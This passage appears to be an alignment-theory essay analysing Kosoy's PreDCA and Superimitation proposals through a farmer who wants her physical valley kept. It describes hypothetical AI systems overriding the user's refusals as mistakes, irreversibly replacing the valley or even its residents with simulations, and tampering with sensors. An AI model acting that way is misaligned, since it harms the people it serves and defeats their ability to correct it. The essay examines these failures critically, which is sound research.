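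Participants might doubt that a simulated friend could be conscious, as Godfrey-Smith does. The researchers should state that the friends are conscious, ask afterwards whether participants accepted this, and separately analyse those who didn't. They should also repeat the survey with gardens, where consciousness isn't at issue. The four gardens could be a flower bed, a full simulation of its growth, silk flowers that staff replace every night, and prepared pictures. Someone who rates the simulated friends as highly as physical ones but rates the simulated flower bed below the physical one probably cares about minds and physical plants rather than computations in general.

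To avoid the freebie problem, participants should be able to rate two lives equally and say how much enjoyment they would give up to move from one to the other. Having them choose for someone who has spent half his life in each setting would limit status quo bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 44% and 56%, the survey would need about 270 people in each group, many more than De Brigard's had.

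### Whether an answer that depends on wording reveals a value

The surveys don't show that people have no settled preference about reality and make up an answer when a philosopher asks. Suppose that the students who read Nozick's story and those who read about Boris were typical of the same population. If 84% of that population would prefer reality in the first case and 45% in the second, then between 29% and 45% would prefer it in both. The minimum is 29% because the two shares add up to 129%, which is 29 points more than the whole population. A substantial minority would therefore give the same answer under either wording, while at least 39% would answer differently.

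People sometimes have good reasons to change their answer between versions of a scenario. Those who would enter a machine only after losing their family are responding to something that matters, and most would defend the change if asked. Someone who switches because the story mentions a pill instead of electrodes would have more trouble defending it. Researchers can therefore show people both versions, point out what differs, and ask whether it should affect their choice. If people still say it should after thinking about it, it is reasonable to count that difference as part of what they value.

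Other people may have no firm view, particularly about simulations with conscious inhabitants, because they have never had to consider them. Their uncertainty doesn't favour computationalism. The students who chose the machine for Boris and those who refused Nozick's were each responding to one unfamiliar story, so it would be wrong to attribute only the refusals to the wording.

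## What happens when an AI pursues values over computations

Many people seem to care about physical things, and many others have no settled view. An AI that works for either group will sometimes have to choose between preserving a physical thing and running a simulation of it that uses fewer resources. Kosoy has made two proposals for how an AI could take its values from the person it serves. Both rely on her account of which programs the world runs, so they are a good test of how such an AI would treat a person's wish to keep the physical original.

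### From a person's program to a loss function

In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Precursors include the person who switched on the AI, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and perhaps distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. To find its user among the precursors, the AI could look for an agent whose actions can affect it very quickly, such as someone in the same room, and use a rough model of human cognition to exclude everything else. It then works out what this person wants and pursues it.

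*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the successor, Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all the agents, finds the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if it contains no user or several. It infers the user's utility function in each remaining hypothesis, then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across them. This informally describes what the AI should optimize, but nobody yet has an algorithm for doing it.

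The AI considers only the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it has no incentive to change her wishes. It also has no reward signal to tamper with. And because an agent is a program in this theory, the AI can in principle work out how the user would respond to choices she has never faced. For example, it could discover that a farmer who has never heard of simulated valleys would refuse one.

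PreDCA weighs each candidate utility function U by the formula

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the user's, judged by U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Someone who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket might want exactly those four in that order. But "red things" is a shorter description that also fits.

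One reader objected that the formula might imply that a person values acting exactly as her own brain does, since she does that perfectly. This could happen if all policies were equally likely in the random draw. Kosoy and Appel suggest favouring policies with short descriptions instead. If the brain takes b bits to describe, the draw then produces the brain's own policy with a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ. This cancels the factor of 2⁻ᵇ for the length of the candidate function, so the candidate scores no higher than complete indifference.

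### A farmer who wants the original valley

Suppose the AI's user is a farmer whose program would respond to each of 20 offers by keeping the physical valley where she lives. In 12 offers, the alternative is no valley. In the other eight, it is a simulation that uses fewer resources. Five of these simulations leave out the valley's residents, and three run everything the valley runs, including its residents. To keep the arithmetic simple, she scores one point under a candidate function whenever she picks the option it ranks higher, and a random policy chooses by coin toss for each offer. The description lengths in the table are invented.

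| What the farmer might value | Choices that fit | Chance that coin tosses do as well | Extra bits | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valley's program | 12 | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| The programs of the valley and its residents | 17 | 0.13% | 5 | 6 |
| The same programs, plus her own refusals | 20 | about 1 in a million | 11 | 129 |
| The physical valley | 20 | about 1 in a million | not available | none |

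The last function fits all her choices, but the AI can't consider it because it isn't defined over computations. If the AI compares only the first two, it will favour the second and treat her three refusals of the complete simulation as mistakes. Superimitation is supposed to pursue the user's goals significantly better than she does, so the AI would correct those mistakes by replacing the valley.

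The third function comes closer to her behaviour but gets her reason wrong. Under this function, she values her own program outputting "refuse". An AI could satisfy this by running her program on the offer, recording the refusal, and replacing the valley anyway.

Learning more about the farmer wouldn't help, since the AI already knows exactly what she would say. By Kosoy's own criterion, an AI is aligned when it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's beliefs. If the farmer's utility depends on which valley is the original, an AI with values over computations can't meet that criterion.

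Kosoy doesn't assume that humans have values over computations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out three possibilities:

- Humans are physicalist agents, whose values do concern computations, and so is the AI.
- Humans are Cartesian agents, whose values concern their own actions and observations, and the AI treats the user's point of view as privileged.
- Humans are Cartesian agents, but the AI is physicalist and translates their values into preferences over computations.

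Under the first and third possibilities, the farmer still has the problem shown in the table. The simplest form of the second would let the AI satisfy her with a good headset, because the loss depends only on what she does and observes. But Kosoy notes that one could extend it to users who value hidden states in their own model of the world. If the farmer's model distinguishes a physical valley from a simulated one, her loss function could then distinguish them too.

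That extension looks like the best of these options for her, though Kosoy has only sketched it. It brings back bridge rules for the user's observations, so the AI might come to believe that it and the farmer live in a simulation. Kosoy considers this tolerable because the farmer would have the same reasons to believe it, so the two would at least agree. But accepting some bridge rules when they belong to the user weakens the case for restricting values to computations.

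### A valley for one unit or a hundred

Suppose a valley is polluted. Restoring it would take 100 units of resources, and running the program of a healthy valley would take 1. The AI's loss is the number of units it uses, plus 1,000 if the program it values doesn't run anywhere in the world. If the AI values only the healthy valley's program, it will run the simulation for a total loss of 1 and leave the physical valley polluted.

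A designer could protect the valley by adding the residents and their interactions with it to the program the AI values. The AI could then simulate just the valley and give the residents headsets. It wouldn't need to use resources to simulate their minds, which already run in the physical world. The table shows what happens if the headsets take 30 units of resources in all and a complete simulation takes 500.

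| What the AI does | Only the valley's program matters | What residents see, say and do also matters | Their bodies matter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores the physical valley | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Runs the valley's program alone | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Runs it and gives residents headsets | 30 | 30 | 1,030 |
| Simulates the valley, residents and their bodies | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The AI chooses to restore the valley only in the last column, where the program includes the residents drinking from the stream and eating what grows in the fields, as well as what they see, say and do. Even then, the AI would choose the complete simulation instead if its cost fell below 100.

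Suppose the cost falls to 50. The AI simulates a healthy valley where every resident prospers, while the original residents remain in the polluted one. Under the best-history rule, the AI's loss is 50 no matter how badly things go for the people outside the computer. The AI would have a reason to strip the physical valley for materials if that lowered the cost of the simulation.

This neglect comes from the best-history rule, not from the computational domain. A rule that adds up the benefits of different histories would give the AI some reason to restore the physical valley as well, because its residents would then live different lives from the simulated ones. Such a rule still can't count the ruined lives as a harm if it must satisfy the monotonicity principle. The 2025 version of the theory drops that principle, so an AI could also subtract something for each ruined life.

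But no choice of rule would make the AI object to replacing the physical residents with a continuation of the same programs. It could end their lives painlessly one night and let the simulated residents wake with the same memories in a clean valley. An AI that subtracted value for ruined lives might prefer this to leaving the residents where they were, if it took fewer resources than restoring the valley. A loss over computations can't express the farmer's objection that the people who woke up were not her neighbours.

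### How much harm Kosoy and Appel expect

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel asked how badly an AI would serve a user if its values had to obey the monotonicity principle and the user's didn't. They imagined a user who cares about patterns in a cellular automaton, and an AI that learns the user's loss function and acts on the best-history version of it. They expected the result to be close to the best possible for the user in all probable scenarios, but cautioned that they might have overlooked serious failures.

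They named two exceptions. The AI might choose wrongly between destroying everything and allowing an even worse future, but they thought something must already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, and judge the outcome by the best one, but they thought it would usually have no incentive to do this.

They did find one case with such an incentive, in which the AI looks for a compromise between several users. It might give Alice and Bob their own worlds. Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities, but the AI would ignore them because Bob's world is going well.

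In 2023 Kosoy made a similar suggestion about an AI that translates its user's values into preferences over computations. The AI would ignore any negative value the user placed on a computation, but she thought this might not matter much because the AI would have no strong incentive to run such computations.

The valley example suggests that these estimates are too optimistic. The AI ends up with one good world and one bad world because simulating a clean valley takes fewer resources than cleaning the real one. It can bring about the bad world without wanting it, just by no longer putting resources into it. An AI that plans by simulating people in detail would also have an ordinary reason to run computations that its user would hate, such as a simulation in which its plan goes badly.

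Kosoy and Appel's model also leaves out the farmer's problem. Their imaginary user cares about patterns in an automaton, which a computer can run as well as anything else. So the estimate covers only the harm that the monotonicity principle and the best-history rule do to someone who already values computations.

### How the other domains would fail the farmer

If an AI's rewards depend on its own observations, it may tamper with its sensors. Superimitation has similar problems if the user's utility function concerns observations. The AI might apply that function to its own observations, but Kosoy points out that an AI that seems to experience a person's enjoyment is very different from a person enjoying herself. If the AI instead improves what the user observes, Kosoy objects that this is an experience machine.

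A more careful approach converts a utility function over states of the world into one over observations. It assigns each possible record of what the AI has done and seen the average utility of the states that could have produced it. This removes the incentive for the simplest kind of cheating, because if the record includes putting a photograph in front of the camera, green pixels no longer indicate a green valley.

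Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the average mixes different possible universes. Suppose that, given a certain record, the valley is healthy with probability 0.9 and dead with probability 0.1, and that a healthy valley is worth 1 and a dead one 0. The record is then worth 0.9 whether the valley is healthy or dead. A proof that the AI will always score close to the maximum by this measure wouldn't guarantee anything about the universe in which the valley is dead.

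| What the AI's values concern | How it could fail the farmer | When the failure becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| Its own observations | It tampers with its cameras | When tampering costs less than restoring the valley |
| The farmer's experiences | It gives her a convincing headset | When headsets are good enough |
| Computations | It replaces the valley with a complete simulation | When computing is cheap enough |
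| Physical states | It values the wrong thing after a change of theory | When its physics changes |
| Things in the farmer's model of the world | It has no clear instructions where her model is wrong or silent | When it meets a case she never considered |

The last two kinds of failure could be as bad as any other. The diamond-making agent that could imagine only classical atoms stopped valuing all the carbon around it. But both are errors in translating what the farmer wants, and better methods or more information about her might prevent them. In the first three rows, the AI may be doing exactly what its values require, and greater competence would only help it find the easier substitute sooner.

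Someone who values only computations would read the table differently. They wouldn't consider it a failure to replace the valley with a complete simulation. If the simulation took fewer resources than restoring the valley, then by their values an AI with physical values would waste resources by restoring it.

### Unequal errors

A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the user is can compare the two possible mistakes. The AI might replace the valley and leave nobody able to bring back an original that turns out to matter, or it might keep the valley and find that it used more resources than it needed to because the original didn't matter.

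Suppose computers have become so cheap that a complete simulation, residents included, costs 1 unit, while restoring the physical valley still costs 100. Let p be the probability that the original matters in itself, and suppose that losing it would then be as bad as losing 1,000 units. The AI should restore the valley if

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 99,

which is true whenever p is above about 0.09. A designer could be 90% sure of computationalism about value and still want the AI to restore the valley.

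An AI can't resolve the uncertainty by replacing the valley to see what happens, because it couldn't undo the experiment. An AI using superimitation might also act on a very large scale, because superimitation doesn't limit the size of its impact. Kosoy considers this an advantage because it keeps the AI capable, but it also makes a mistake about values more harmful.

A computationalist can reply that the waste is much larger than 99 units, because the same resources could run 99 more valleys, each with its own community of conscious people. If each of those valleys is also worth 1,000 units, restoring the physical one forgoes 99,000 units, and the AI should restore it only if p is above 0.99. If the same choice arose for every forest and planet, keeping physical things could prevent far more good lives than the physical world contains.

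This reply depends on how the AI combines histories. Under the best-history rule, once one valley flourishes, the other 99 add nothing, so the argument doesn't apply to an AI that follows the 2021 recipes. The argument works only if the AI's rule adds up different histories and if creating a new community is as important as keeping an existing one, a premise many people would reject.

Even if one accepts both, the waste doesn't have to be permanent. The AI could restore the valley now and convert it later if people conclude that originals don't matter. Suppose settling the question takes ten years and the simulated valleys could then run for a million years. Waiting would lose only one part in 100,000 of their value, or about 1 unit, and keeping the valley would be worthwhile if p were above about 0.001. But philosophers may not settle the question in ten years, or ever, and the loss grows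 the longer the AI waits.

A compromise could largely satisfy both sides. With 10,000 units of resources, the AI could use 100 to restore the valley and the rest to run 9,900 simulated ones. The farmer would have her valley, and the computationalist would still have 99% of the simulations that all 10,000 units could run. A compromise would be harder if people wanted most of the physical world left alone.

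In a more elaborate version of Physicalist Superimitation, the AI performs Nash bargaining between all the people who might be its user. It looks for policies that benefit each of them compared with a fallback, and chooses the one for which the product of their gains is highest. But if every possible user's utility function concerns computations, none of them gains anything from the valley being the original, so the bargaining gives no weight to it. The AI can be uncertain about which programs the farmer values, but it assumes that she values only programs.

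The designers would therefore have to allow for other domains or add a separate safeguard, such as requiring the farmer's consent before the AI replaces anything irreversibly. Without the safeguard, the farmer could protest when the machines arrived, but the AI would already have predicted her protest and counted it as a mistake. The safeguard would be a form of corrigibility, which means that an AI accepts correction from people. Physicalist Superimitation isn't based on corrigibility, and Kosoy is relatively pessimistic about approaches that are, though she thinks some weak versions may be feasible.
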